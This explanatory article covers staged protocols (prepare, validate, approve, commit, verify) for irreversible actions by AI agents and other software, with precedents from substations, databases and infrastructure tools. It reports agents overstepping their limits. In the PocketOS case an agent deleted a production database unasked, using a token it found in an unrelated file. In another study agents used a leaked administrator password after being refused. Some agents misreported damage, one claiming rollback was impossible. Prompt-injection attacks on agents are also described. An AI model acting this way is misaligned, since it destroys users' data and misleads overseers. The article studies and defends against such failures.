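# Preparing, validating, approving, committing and verifying high-risk automated actions

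## Why high-risk actions are split into phases

Computer programs now carry out many actions that people once performed by hand. Scripts delete old disks, bank software releases payments, and AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call and with what arguments) change who may read a database. Most such actions are easy to reverse, but some are irreversible, meaning that nobody can fully undo their effects once those effects have left the system that caused them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for agents that work under human supervision, treats an action as irreversible if the software that runs the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own. That software can undo a file write that is still in memory, but not a sent email or a change to a file on a remote server it does not control.

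A staged protocol splits an irreversible action into five phases. A refusal in any of the first four ends the attempt before the outside system changes.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | The failure it exists to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A request, often in ordinary language | The prepared action: a complete, fixed record of the operation, its target, every argument and the expected effect | A vague request whose gaps the agent fills with guesses |
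| Validate | The prepared action and the current state of the outside system | A pass or a refusal, with the facts behind it | A wrong target, a missing permission, or a precondition (a fact that must hold for the action to be safe and allowed) that is false |
| Approve | The prepared action and the validator's findings | A yes or no that covers exactly this record | An action that breaks no rule but that nobody responsible wants |
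| Commit | The prepared action, its approval and a fresh look at the facts | One execution, or a block | A missing approval, an altered action, or a change in the world since the check |
| Verify | A new reading of the outside system | A confirmed result, a mismatch or an honest "unknown" | A call that returns success although the result is wrong or incomplete |

The division into five phases is a convention. *CAVA* (2026), a protocol for governing AI agents, has stages for capturing, normalising, interpreting, fingerprinting, binding and closing an action, with an optional signature at the end. Most of these stages come before execution, which has no stage of its own. The timing of the checks matters more than the number of phases. *Cordon* (2026) sorts existing protections for agents by when they decide whether an effect may become permanent or visible, from defences that act before the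 agent plans anything to recovery and audit after the fact. An early check can block damage but has little actual behaviour to inspect, while a late one has much more to inspect but may come after the damage is permanent.

### An example and its roles

Suppose that at 10:00 on a Tuesday, a developer asks a coding agent to delete vol-17, an unused 40 GB staging volume. A volume is a disk that a cloud provider rents out over the network. Staging is the copy of a system in which engineers test changes, separate from production, the copy that customers use. The provider took its last snapshot, a copy of the disk's contents at one moment, at 02:00 that morning and stores it apart from the volume. No service has used vol-17 since an engineer detached the last one, a test database called orders-test, nine days earlier.

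The developer is the requester. The agent writes the prepared action: delete vol-17 in staging, removing only that volume and keeping its snapshot. A validator, which can be ordinary code without a language model, queries the provider to check which environment the volume belongs to, which services use it and whether the snapshot exists. An approver reads the record and approves it. The commit adapter, the only component with the credential for deleting volumes, repeats the checks whose results could be out of date and sends the request. Finally, an observer lists the provider's volumes and snapshots to check what was deleted and what remains.

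One person can fill two of these roles, and in a small company the requester and the approver may well be the same developer. The agent should not fill any of the last four. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Guarded Commits*. Before agents, a person who approved a code change on GitHub usually also held the login session that authorised the merge, so approval and the power to act came together. Now an agent process may hold the credential while the human reads the change in another window, and the merge can go through even if the human objects. The paper proposes confining the credential to the adapter, so that an attacker who takes over the agent can prevent an action but cannot forge an approval or bypass the check.

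This guarantee depends on the adapter and the approval record being trustworthy, which Bindschaedler and colleagues assume. They also don't establish whether a given agent product prevents the agent from accessing the credential. They replayed recorded decisions to show that the design is feasible, but did not test whether it works better than the approval systems companies already use.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a scheme in which the application or task owner states which changes are acceptable, a separate interface to the database or service establishes which changes occurred, and the runtime compares the two. They write that if the agent supplied either the acceptable changes or the account of what changed, validation would amount to the agent vouching for itself.

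### A precedent from electrical substations

Databases also split changes into phases. In two-phase commit, every participant first guarantees that it can apply a change. The control of circuit breakers, the switches that interrupt current in the power grid, is a closer precedent for the full sequence. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication between substation devices, has a direct mode in which one message moves the switch. According to *IEC 61850 control model*, in the documentation for the control-room program WinCC OA, direct control cannot prevent conflicts when several clients send commands at once. For critical equipment, the standard therefore provides another mode, select-before-operate with enhanced security.

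To close a breaker in this mode, the operator's program first sends a SelectWithValue message containing the intended value ("close"), the sender's identity, a sequence number and a time stamp. The breaker does not move yet, but the device can already test the value. NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013) explains that the device can compare the value with its interlocking information, the rules that forbid unsafe combinations of switch positions, and can refuse the request immediately. The device can also reject a message whose time stamp is too old. A plain Select contains neither the value nor the time stamp.

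If the tests succeed, the device reserves itself. In the successful close command described in ABB's technical manual *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC*, the switch controller requests a reservation, receives the grant, marks itself as selected and then acknowledges the selection. Only the client that made the selection can then continue the sequence, and Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* requires the device to answer requests from any other client with a refusal. The reservation expires after a set time. The operator's program waits for confirmation. In WinCC OA, it should read the reply to its own request, because the general "selected" flag does not identify the client that made the selection.

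The Operate command comes next and must carry the same value as the selection. The device code in Beckhoff's *Server*, a sample program for industrial controllers, stores the address of the selecting client and compares the values in the two messages, so that nobody can select "close" and then operate "open". In ABB's sequence, the controller acknowledges the command, the breaker's reported position changes from intermediate to closed, and a CommandTermination message ends the operation. The controller then clears the selection and releases the reservation.

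NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) describes a breaker that immediately reports that it has opened, but sends the termination message only after its drive spring has recharged, because it cannot accept another command before then. The operator therefore receives separate signals for "command accepted", "switch moved" and "sequence complete". The article also notes that "enhanced security" has nothing to do with cyber security, and proposes "control with confirmed feedback" as the proper name.

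Four of the five phases are easy to find here, but approval is weak because the same operator selects and operates the breaker. The operator can recheck the selection before acting, but no second person reviews it.

### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Press accounts contradict each other. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool involved, but Cursor was running one of Anthropic's models. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that the agent had found a key for Amazon's cloud, but the founder and the hosting provider, Railway, both describe a Railway token.

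In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging when it met a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. It then sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with a volume's identifier. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the request, which Crane published, shows that Railway needed only the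 volume's identifier.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming the token and the request but disputing two of Crane's claims. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were gone, and restored his service from a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface, but Railway kept further copies at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway restored the data two days after the deletion, within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact.

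Each step of this chain belongs to a different phase. Preparation would have turned the idea of deleting something to repair a credential into a proposed action, and anyone comparing it with the task would have seen that the task included no deletion. Validation would have checked the guess about staging. Looking up the volume should have shown that production depended on it, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Approval would have shown a person the words "production database, including backups". PocketOS had a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but it was part of the agent's instructions and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

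The stolen token is the hardest step to stop. A commit adapter protects nothing while a second credential with the same powers is in a file that the agent can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that such coding tools usually run terminal commands with the user's own credentials within reach. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small open-weight models tasks on nine kinds of database. In the runs with restricted permissions, they left an administrator's password in an application table. Agents read the password and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. This was rare overall, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. The rates for such small models are weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, but the behaviour is the same one that Crane described.

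Verification would have come too late to save the volume. It might not even have shortened the outage, since anyone with only the customer's view of Railway would have concluded, as Crane did, that the backups no longer existed. Kaya and colleagues compare the case with two others, in which agents deleted production databases at the software community SaaStr and the course provider DataTalks.Club. In all three cases, the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach. Railway has since added such a layer to its API. The company announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volume deletions through the API can be reversed for 48 hours, as deletions through its web dashboard already could.

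### What a single call cannot provide

An "are you sure?" prompt would have helped very little in the PocketOS case, because the request contained only a token, the name of an operation and a string of characters. It did not include the environment, the dependent services or any information about backups. Reviewers need a description of the action that includes these details and does not change between review and execution. Without such a description, logs are also a poor substitute for approvals. In an example from Bindschaedler and colleagues, a log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not show which version she approved or under which policy.

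A single call also executes on arrival, so nobody gets a chance to refuse it. This is normal for tools that agents use. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examines servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It defines a tool as destructive if a call to it can permanently delete or overwrite data, send a message, transfer money or run any command the caller supplies. An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). About 70% have no label marking them as destructive, but that estimate is much less certain (43% to 88%) because the automatic search missed most destructive tools and the study had to correct for them using a sample of 40 code repositories. The program on the user's side may still ask for confirmation, but the server cannot rely on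 that.

A response of "success" means only that the receiving system accepted and ran the request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes invoice 4711 from pending to paid, which the application has approved. The database makes the change and returns success, but a trigger, a rule stored inside the database, also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Reading the invoice back would confirm the payment status but would not reveal the notification.

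An agent's own report is also poor evidence of what it changed. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials where it caused any, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. At SaaStr, an agent told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data.

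### Delay and stale checks

Splitting an action into phases slows it down, since each phase takes time and a human approver may take hours. If every file edit had to pass through all five phases, an agent would lose most of its usefulness, and its users would soon switch the protocol off.

Designers limit the delay by keeping most actions out of the staged procedure. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* sends reversible calls through a buffer that can roll them back and stages only irreversible ones. On *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a deployed platform where agents help run scientific computations, agents can read logs and documentation freely and change files inside the user's own project. Submitting a computation always requires confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands. The delay then affects only a small share of the work, if the actions are sorted correctly.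 PocketOS shows the risk of sorting them wrongly, since Railway's dashboard held volume deletions for 48 hours while its programming interface treated them as routine.

Another objection is that splitting an action into phases creates a new danger. Suppose the validator finds at 10:05 that no service uses vol-17, an engineer attaches a new database to the volume at noon, and the approver approves the action at 13:00. The approval then rests on a fact that is no longer true. Security engineers call the interval between checking a fact and acting on it the check-to-use gap, and a slow approval makes it longer.

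Using a single call does not avoid the problem, because an agent that lists volumes, reasons for a while and then deletes one is also acting on an old reading. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looked for this flaw in language-model agents that plan and call tools in sequence. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, it was the first study devoted to the subject; it used 66 test tasks, and its combined defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. One of those defences merges the checking call and the acting call into a single operation. This is compatible with splitting an action into phases if the early check informs the approver and the commit adapter checks again as part of the execution. Substations shorten the gap by making the selection expire and preventing other clients from operating the breaker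 while it lasts.

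## Fixing the action before anything happens

Preparation turns a request into a prepared action, the record that all later phases work from. People usually describe the resource they mean, but services require its exact identifier. If a developer writes "delete the old test disk", the system has to find that disk's identifier. A language model that does this from memory may produce an identifier that belongs to a different disk or to none.

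*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) moves this step out of the model. In the work-order system it describes, which serves companies with many stores, an agent can write "downtown branch", and ordinary backend code searches for matching stores and scores them. If one score is high enough, the code selects that store. Otherwise, it returns the candidates and the agent has to choose. For 25 of the system's 85 tools, a preview then shows what the action would do. For example, the preview of a repair ticket names the store and an employee the agent never specified, whom the system assigned based on the shift rota. If the action needs approval, the system saves all of these values and later executes from the saved copy, so they don't change while the approver decides.

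The paper compared these tools with conventional ones that require exact identifiers, running 50 tasks on each with the same mid-range language model. Errors from wrong or invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2, and successful tasks rose from 32 to 44. The new tools also suggested next steps and gave more helpful error messages, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the lookup. All the tasks came from one company's system. Average use of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, rose by 680, although the paper elsewhere lists the same 680 tokens as a saving.

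The agent can still choose wrongly. In one of Pan and Hou's examples, a search returns two stores with scores of 0.85 and 0.72, and the agent picks one from context. A reviewer needs to see that choice before a deletion, so the prepared action should keep the words of the request next to the identifier the agent chose.

It should also write out the defaults. If a caller leaves out an argument, the service fills in a value of its own, and that value can matter more than anything the caller wrote. The PocketOS request, for example, did not mention backups, but Railway's deletion included them. For vol-17, the record could look like this:

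| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Delete vol-17, the unused staging volume" (developer, Tuesday, 10:00) | The developer's message |
| Operation | Delete a volume | The request |
| Target | vol-17, 40 GB, staging environment | The provider's list of volumes |
| Delete snapshots too? | No | Written out, whatever the provider's default |
| Detach services first? | No | Written out, whatever the provider's default |
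| Expected to disappear | vol-17 and its contents | Worked out from the fields above |
| Expected to remain | The 02:00 snapshot and every other volume, snapshot and service | Worked out from the fields above |
| State behind these expectations | No service attached for nine days; snapshot present | The provider, read at 10:02 |

The record leaves nothing for a model to interpret later. If it contained the instruction "delete the volume if it looks unused", the executing component would have to interpret "unused" after the approver had approved the action. A complete record also lets later phases compute a digest, a short fingerprint that reveals any change to the record.

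### Two-phase commit

A complete record fixes the request that the commit adapter will send, but the provider may still reject the request or fail to carry it out. In databases, "prepared" has a stronger meaning that also addresses this problem.

Suppose a bank transfer takes money from an account in one database and adds it to an account in another. Either both changes must happen or neither must. In two-phase commit, a coordinator first asks each database to prepare. Each database carries out its half without making the result visible, writes enough to its log to finish or undo the work after a crash, and then votes on whether to commit. If both vote yes, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells both databases, which make their changes permanent and release the locks on their data. If either votes no or takes too long to answer, the coordinator tells both to abort, and they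 undo their work.

In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) describe the protocol through the states of each participant. A participant starts as "working", may become "prepared", and ends as "committed" or "aborted". A working participant can abort on its own for any reason. Once prepared, it can no longer do so and has to wait for the coordinator. No participant can commit until all of them have prepared. A participant that votes yes must therefore be able to commit whenever the coordinator instructs it to, even if it crashes and restarts in between.

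This promise adds considerable overhead. With N participants, a successful transaction takes 3N − 1 messages, or five for the two bank databases, and each participant has to write to permanent storage before it votes. If the coordinator fails after every participant has voted yes, the participants can't determine whether it decided to commit. They have to wait, with their data locked, until someone repairs the coordinator. Gray and Lamport avoid this dependence on a single coordinator by using a group of 2F + 1 coordinators, which can continue as long as F + 1 of them work.

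If the cloud provider took part in such a protocol and voted yes for vol-17, it would have to refuse every attempt to attach the volume until the commit adapter had decided. It would also have to remain able to delete the volume even after its own servers failed. The reservation in a substation is similar, but it expires, and a prepared vote must never expire. Most outside services offer neither prepared votes nor reservations. A provider has little reason to let a customer's program lock its resources indefinitely.

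*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lists such services among the reasons agents can leave work half finished. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) says that no software layer above the services can fix this. If a task ends with a payment and an email, the payment can succeed and the email can then fail, even after repeated retries. The paper's system, which controls when an agent's actions take effect, reports this result to the operator as a "partial commit".

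### Substitutes for the promise

Without a prepared vote, a designer has to choose a weaker option. The options differ in how much the outside system commits to and how much can still change before execution.

The strongest way to fix an action in advance is a real hold, where the outside system sets something aside. A program can open a database transaction, delete some rows, count them, and only then decide whether to commit or roll back. But until the program commits, the transaction is in what Gray and Lamport call the working state, so the database can still abort it, for example because the connection drops. The hold also covers only that database, so rolling back doesn't undo an email the program sent in the meantime.

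Payment cards have a similar hold. The bank authorises a purchase by reserving the amount, and the merchant captures the money later. The authorisation lapses if the merchant waits too long, and the merchant can capture less than the authorised amount. Holds can also cost money. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a travel agent program reserves a flight, a hotel and a car before it knows whether the whole trip will work, and cancelling the hotel incurs a fee. The providers see the reservations from the start, so the program can cancel them later but cannot hide that it made them.

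#### Saved plans and dry runs

A saved plan fixes the list of operations, but it reserves nothing in the outside system. HashiCorp's Terraform tool changes cloud resources to match a set of text files. Its plan command reads the current resources, compares them with the files and lists the actions that would remove the differences. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a user can save this plan to a file, which then contains the full configuration, the values of all planned changes and the user's chosen options. Any secrets in the file are in readable text, so a team should not simply attach it to an approval request.

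Terraform can later execute the file with its apply command. The user cannot add planning options at that point because, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the file already holds the final results of the decisions those options affect. This makes the saved plan close to a prepared action, but Terraform executes it without a confirmation prompt because passing the file counts as approval. Any program that can run the command can therefore "approve" the plan, so a team that wants a person's approval has to enforce it elsewhere.

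Terraform checks whether a saved plan is out of date, as a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes. Each snapshot of Terraform's record of the resources it manages has a "lineage", which identifies the series, and a serial number, which rises with each new snapshot. The plan file stores both values, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless both match the latest snapshot. The check does not cover the cloud resources themselves. If an engineer attached a database to vol-17 through the provider's website at noon, and nobody ran Terraform afterwards, the two values would still match and the plan would pass.

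HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes other differences between planning and execution. Terraform stops with an error if someone has upgraded it or one of its plugins since the plan, but it cannot detect whether the credentials for planning and applying belong to the same account. A team may well use two sets, giving the agent read-only access for planning and the commit adapter write access. The team then has to check for itself that both sets belong to the same account. Applying one plan also invalidates all others based on the same state. HashiCorp therefore recommends having only one plan outstanding at a time, so a slow approver delays everyone else.

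CloudFormation, a similar tool from Amazon's cloud division AWS, calls its plans change sets. An ordinary change set compares the new template, the text file that describes the resources, with the last template deployed, so it misses any change an engineer has made by hand since then. On 18 November 2025, AWS (2025) launched "drift-aware" change sets, which also read the actual configuration. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, the tool reads the configuration when the user creates the change set, so the comparison does not include later manual changes. For some types of resource, the tool falls back to comparing templates, and for passwords it compares against the previously deployed value. A drift-aware change set can also make changes the user did not intend, such as reverting an emergency repair, because it brings all resources into line with the template, including those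 that the new version did not touch. The preview would show such a reversal.

AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set can also fail when CloudFormation executes it, even though the tool checks for common errors in advance. These checks can be narrow. When an update would delete a storage bucket, the check described in AWS's *Validate stack deployments* looks only for objects in the bucket. If it finds any, it reports how many but does not block the change set.

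Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has a dry run that works differently. The server takes a request through all the usual stages except storage and returns the object it would have stored. Since the server applies its own rules, this can reveal a refusal that a comparison of text files would miss. But the dry run does not fix the result for later use. The client must send the real request separately, and the server processes it from the beginning. According to the Kubernetes documentation, users should not rely on a dry run's generated names, identifiers, time stamps or network addresses, or on any field set by the plug-ins that can alter a request, because these values will probably differ in the real one.

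Dry runs would be most useful for deletions, but they can omit a deletion's most important effects. When someone deletes an object that needs clean-up, Kubernetes first stores a deletion time, which triggers separate programs to begin the clean-up. A dry run doesn't store a deletion time, so the clean-up never starts and the response can't include what it would have removed.

Kubernetes requires the same authorisation for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent allowed to dry-run a deletion is also allowed to perform it. To withhold that permission from the agent, the commit adapter would have to do the dry run on its behalf.

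#### Rehearsals and descriptions

A rehearsal runs the real action on a copy of the system. It can reveal effects missing from a plan, such as the database trigger that added an unapproved notification in Zhang and colleagues' invoice example. Its results apply to the original only as far as the copy resembles it. For example, an engineer could restore the 02:00 snapshot of vol-17 to a new volume and delete that volume, but this would show only that deletion works. It would not reveal the main danger, that a service depends on vol-17, because no service would depend on the copy.

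A bare description is the weakest substitute for a fixed action. An agent's sentence "I will delete the unused staging volume" fixes neither the target nor the arguments, and the agent may write a different request once someone agrees. Even a detailed description can have this weakness. If a Terraform user doesn't save the plan, the result is a "speculative plan", which Terraform cannot execute. Some users of HashiCorp's hosted service can review a speculative plan but cannot apply a saved one when they start a run from the command line and the service executes it remotely. The later run makes a new plan, and HashiCorp warns that if the infrastructure has changed in the meantime, Terraform may make changes that nobody could review.

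### Preparing a whole task

If a service has no way to hold an action, the software around the agent can hold back the request. Mohammadi and colleagues do this for emails, transfers and other irreversible actions. The agent receives a message that its email is queued, and the email leaves only when the whole transaction commits. In their test, the system released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. This works only if developers label each tool correctly, because the system immediately executes any action labelled reversible. If the transaction then fails, the system relies on compensation, a second action that offsets the first.

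*Cordon*, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, applies the same idea to everything an agent does in a task. Their system intercepts each tool call and applies changes to local files in "shadow state", a private version of the workspace that the agent can read but nobody else sees. Messages, network requests and other outward effects wait in an "outbox". Cordon also records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. At the end, it validates the task as a whole and either commits or discards it.

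The paper gives this condition for a commit:

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

*T* is the transaction, here meaning the whole task. *C<sub>t</sub>* is the set of constraints at time *t*, which covers what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the system's policy. *E* contains the outward effects, and *W* and *D* contain the local writes and deletions. Cordon may therefore commit only if the task satisfies the current constraints, all outward effects are still in the outbox, and it can still undo every local change.

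The validation is meant to catch harm that no single call reveals. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the team's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. A reviewer who saw these calls one at a time could reasonably approve all of them.

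Cordon marks the log as containing a secret. When the agent writes the summary, Cordon links the log to the summary. When the agent uses the summary for the Slack message, Cordon links the summary to the message. The note stays in shadow state and the message stays in the outbox. During validation, Cordon finds a path from the secret through the summary to an outside channel. If the agent has no authority to send such material there, *valid* is false, and Cordon cancels the message and discards the note.

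A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would miss it if the agent had rephrased or encoded it. Cordon's links don't depend on the wording, but they can cause it to block too much. If the agent wrote a summary and removed the key, the summary would still count as derived from a secret, and Cordon would stop it unless the channel was authorised.

Shadow state also lets a reviewer see a command's effects instead of only the command. In one test case, an agent runs a clean-up command inside a folder where it has permission to delete files. A sandbox that checks only the location would allow this. Cordon runs the command on its private version of the folder and lists the files it would delete. The list exceeds the limit in its policy, so Cordon aborts before deleting any real files. If Cordon does commit, it first writes a manifest of the pending changes and effects, then applies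 the local changes only if they still match the manifest.

This advantage would not apply to vol-17, because Cordon has no private version of the provider's storage. The deletion would wait in the outbox as a request, with its result still unknown. Any step that needed the result, such as checking the freed capacity, would have to wait until after the commit.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which they built by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 violations, while adapters modelled on the existing defences stopped 14 before the commit, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

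The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The Cordon paper uses its own workflows, built around the kind of failure that Cordon addresses, and the rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation in such tests. The adapters imitated the defences, and each faced only the five workflows of its own type, so the 14 is not the score of any real product or of several defences working together. Cordon did not reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, and 100% both ways on a subset of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. These results give little indication of how often Cordon would block a harmless message based on a sensitive log.

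In a separate test of five failed tasks, Cordon rolled back the agent's local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, and the work could resume in all 15. Rollback is fast because Cordon only has to discard changes that are still in shadow state. Cordon cannot recall a message that has already left the outbox.

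## Checking permissions, target and preconditions

The validator has to establish that the developer has permission to delete vol-17, that vol-17 is the volume the developer meant, and that deleting it now would do no harm. Each check needs its own evidence, and an action can pass two checks and still be a disaster, such as when an authorised person deletes the wrong disk.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents fail such checks and why. The researchers placed a rule checker between five open-weight models and the tools of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The checker stopped 1,702 calls, some for more than one reason. The agent lacked authority in 572 calls, and 268 calls concerned something the customer did not own. The agent acted too early in 411 calls, usually before confirming the customer's identity or reading the record,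 and 313 calls broke an outright prohibition.

### Permissions

The permission check establishes whether someone with authority over vol-17 allows this deletion now. If the check fails, a later approval cannot correct the failure, because the approver may also lack authority over the volume.

When a service accepts a token, this shows only that the token can perform the operation, not that the requester is allowed to. Railway, for example, accepted PocketOS's web-domain token for a deletion that nobody had allowed. For vol-17, acceptance shows even less, because the commit adapter's credential works for every volume in the account, whoever made the request. The validator therefore has to look up which operations the developer is allowed to perform, in which environment, and until when.

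The agent should not supply the information used to check its own calls. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can propose a call, but trusted services use registered records to determine whose authority the call uses and how risky it is. When the researchers gave an attacker full control of the agent, the system blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. Its strictest setting, which accepts only actions from an exact approved list, reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by 35 to 44 percentage points.

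A permission must also cover the exact action at the time it is executed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, an approval did not cover what the agent executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. Advisories record only flaws that someone found and reported, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

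Checking each fact separately can also produce a permission that nobody gave. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an owner approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner approves the change again but then withdraws this second approval. A validator that looks for a live approval finds the first one. If it separately looks for a record that matches the current version, it finds the version number attached to the second. Both facts are genuine and current, yet no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single justification *J* that meets every requirement *r*:

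$$\exists J\,\forall r:\ J \text{ meets } r$$

Separate checks establish only the weaker claim that each requirement has some justification that meets it:

$$\forall r\,\exists J:\ J \text{ meets } r$$

### Target identity

A name is weak evidence of a volume's identity, because an engineer can delete a volume called "staging-data" and give the same name to a new one. Providers usually assign an identifier to only one object and don't reuse it. But an identifier such as "vol-17" doesn't show which account or environment the volume belongs to, so the validator has to look it up with the provider and check the result against the request, which was for "staging".

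#### A production database in the wrong field

In July 2026, an agent erased a live database that it had permission to use. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and quotes the developer's Reddit post, which says that the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on that post, describes how the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the project's database at Supabase, a hosting company, and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command in the database management tool Prisma, and entered the live database's address in the field for the "shadow database".

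In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) explains why this was fatal. The shadow database is a disposable copy in which older versions of Prisma replay all past structural changes to work out what the real database should look like. Prisma wipes it without asking at the start of every run. Prisma usually creates the copy itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so their users have to supply an address for it. The documentation warned against entering the same address for both databases.

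The command reset all 22 tables. According to Antipov, two disappeared completely because the project's outdated change files had never included them. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

A permission check would have passed, because the developer had granted access to this database. The command's name would not have alarmed a reviewer either, since a "diff" normally only compares two things. The danger came from which field the agent put the address in. To catch it, a validator must treat that field as naming a database Prisma will erase, then test whether that database is disposable. Comparing the two addresses as text would catch an exact copy, but different addresses can lead to the same database. Connecting with read-only access and inspecting the contents is safer. A database that contains user accounts and reviews is probably not disposable.

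Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure, and runs a planned change only if the marker matches the change's starting version. Madden writes that this stops a change sent to the wrong address, but it does so only if the versions differ. Staging and production databases are often at the same version, and the marker as Madden describes it would not tell them apart, so a validator would still need a separate record of the environment.

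#### How many objects, and who chose them

The target check also has to cover the number of objects. If the request names a pattern such as "staging-*", the validator should expand it into a list of identifiers and compare the count with the one in the prepared action. For vol-17, the expected numbers are one volume and no snapshots. Prisma 8 can enforce a crude version of this rule by rejecting any database deletion without a condition limiting which rows it deletes.

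The validator should check file paths after the computer has filled in any variables, because a command that contains a variable has no fixed target until then. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that deletion to a "variable collision".

Some systems also check where an identifier came from. The rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) trace each argument to its origin. They can require an agent to choose an identifier from a list a tool returned or, more strictly, require the value to come from the user or from records the operator maintains. An identifier the model invented would fail either rule.

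*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a rule of this type on AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. In the banking tasks, the agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. None of the 288 attacked runs sent money to the attacker's account, while almost half of the attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded. But in eight runs the agent made the payment the attacker had requested and sent it to a known payee instead, which the rule allowed. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Taking the target from a trusted source makes a wrong target less likely, but the agent can still pick the wrong item from a genuine list.

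### Preconditions

The deletion can be harmful even when the permission and target are right, because a service may depend on the volume. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) divide the conditions for a safe action into four clauses. The operational clause concerns the resource's state. For example, a job must have failed before someone restarts it. The policy clause requires that the rules currently allow the action. The integrity clause requires that the resource is intact, which it may not be if an earlier attempt only partly succeeded. The duplicate clause requires that nobody has already applied the effect.

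One of their sixteen operations, deleting an orphaned file, closely resembles the deletion of vol-17. Its contract, the written list of conditions and effects for an operation, requires that the file has no references and that nobody has deleted it yet, in addition to the policy and integrity clauses. A full predicate for vol-17 also includes the target check and the snapshot:

$$\text{Safe}(t) = \text{Target} \land \text{Policy} \land \text{Unused} \land \text{Unreferenced} \land \text{Recoverable} \land \text{Intact} \land \text{NotDone}$$

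All seven clauses must be true at the same time *t*.

| Clause | Condition for vol-17 | Where the validator reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The identifier matches exactly one volume, in the staging environment of the company's account | The provider's volume record |
| Policy | The developer may delete staging volumes, and no change freeze or legal hold applies | The access rules and the register of holds |
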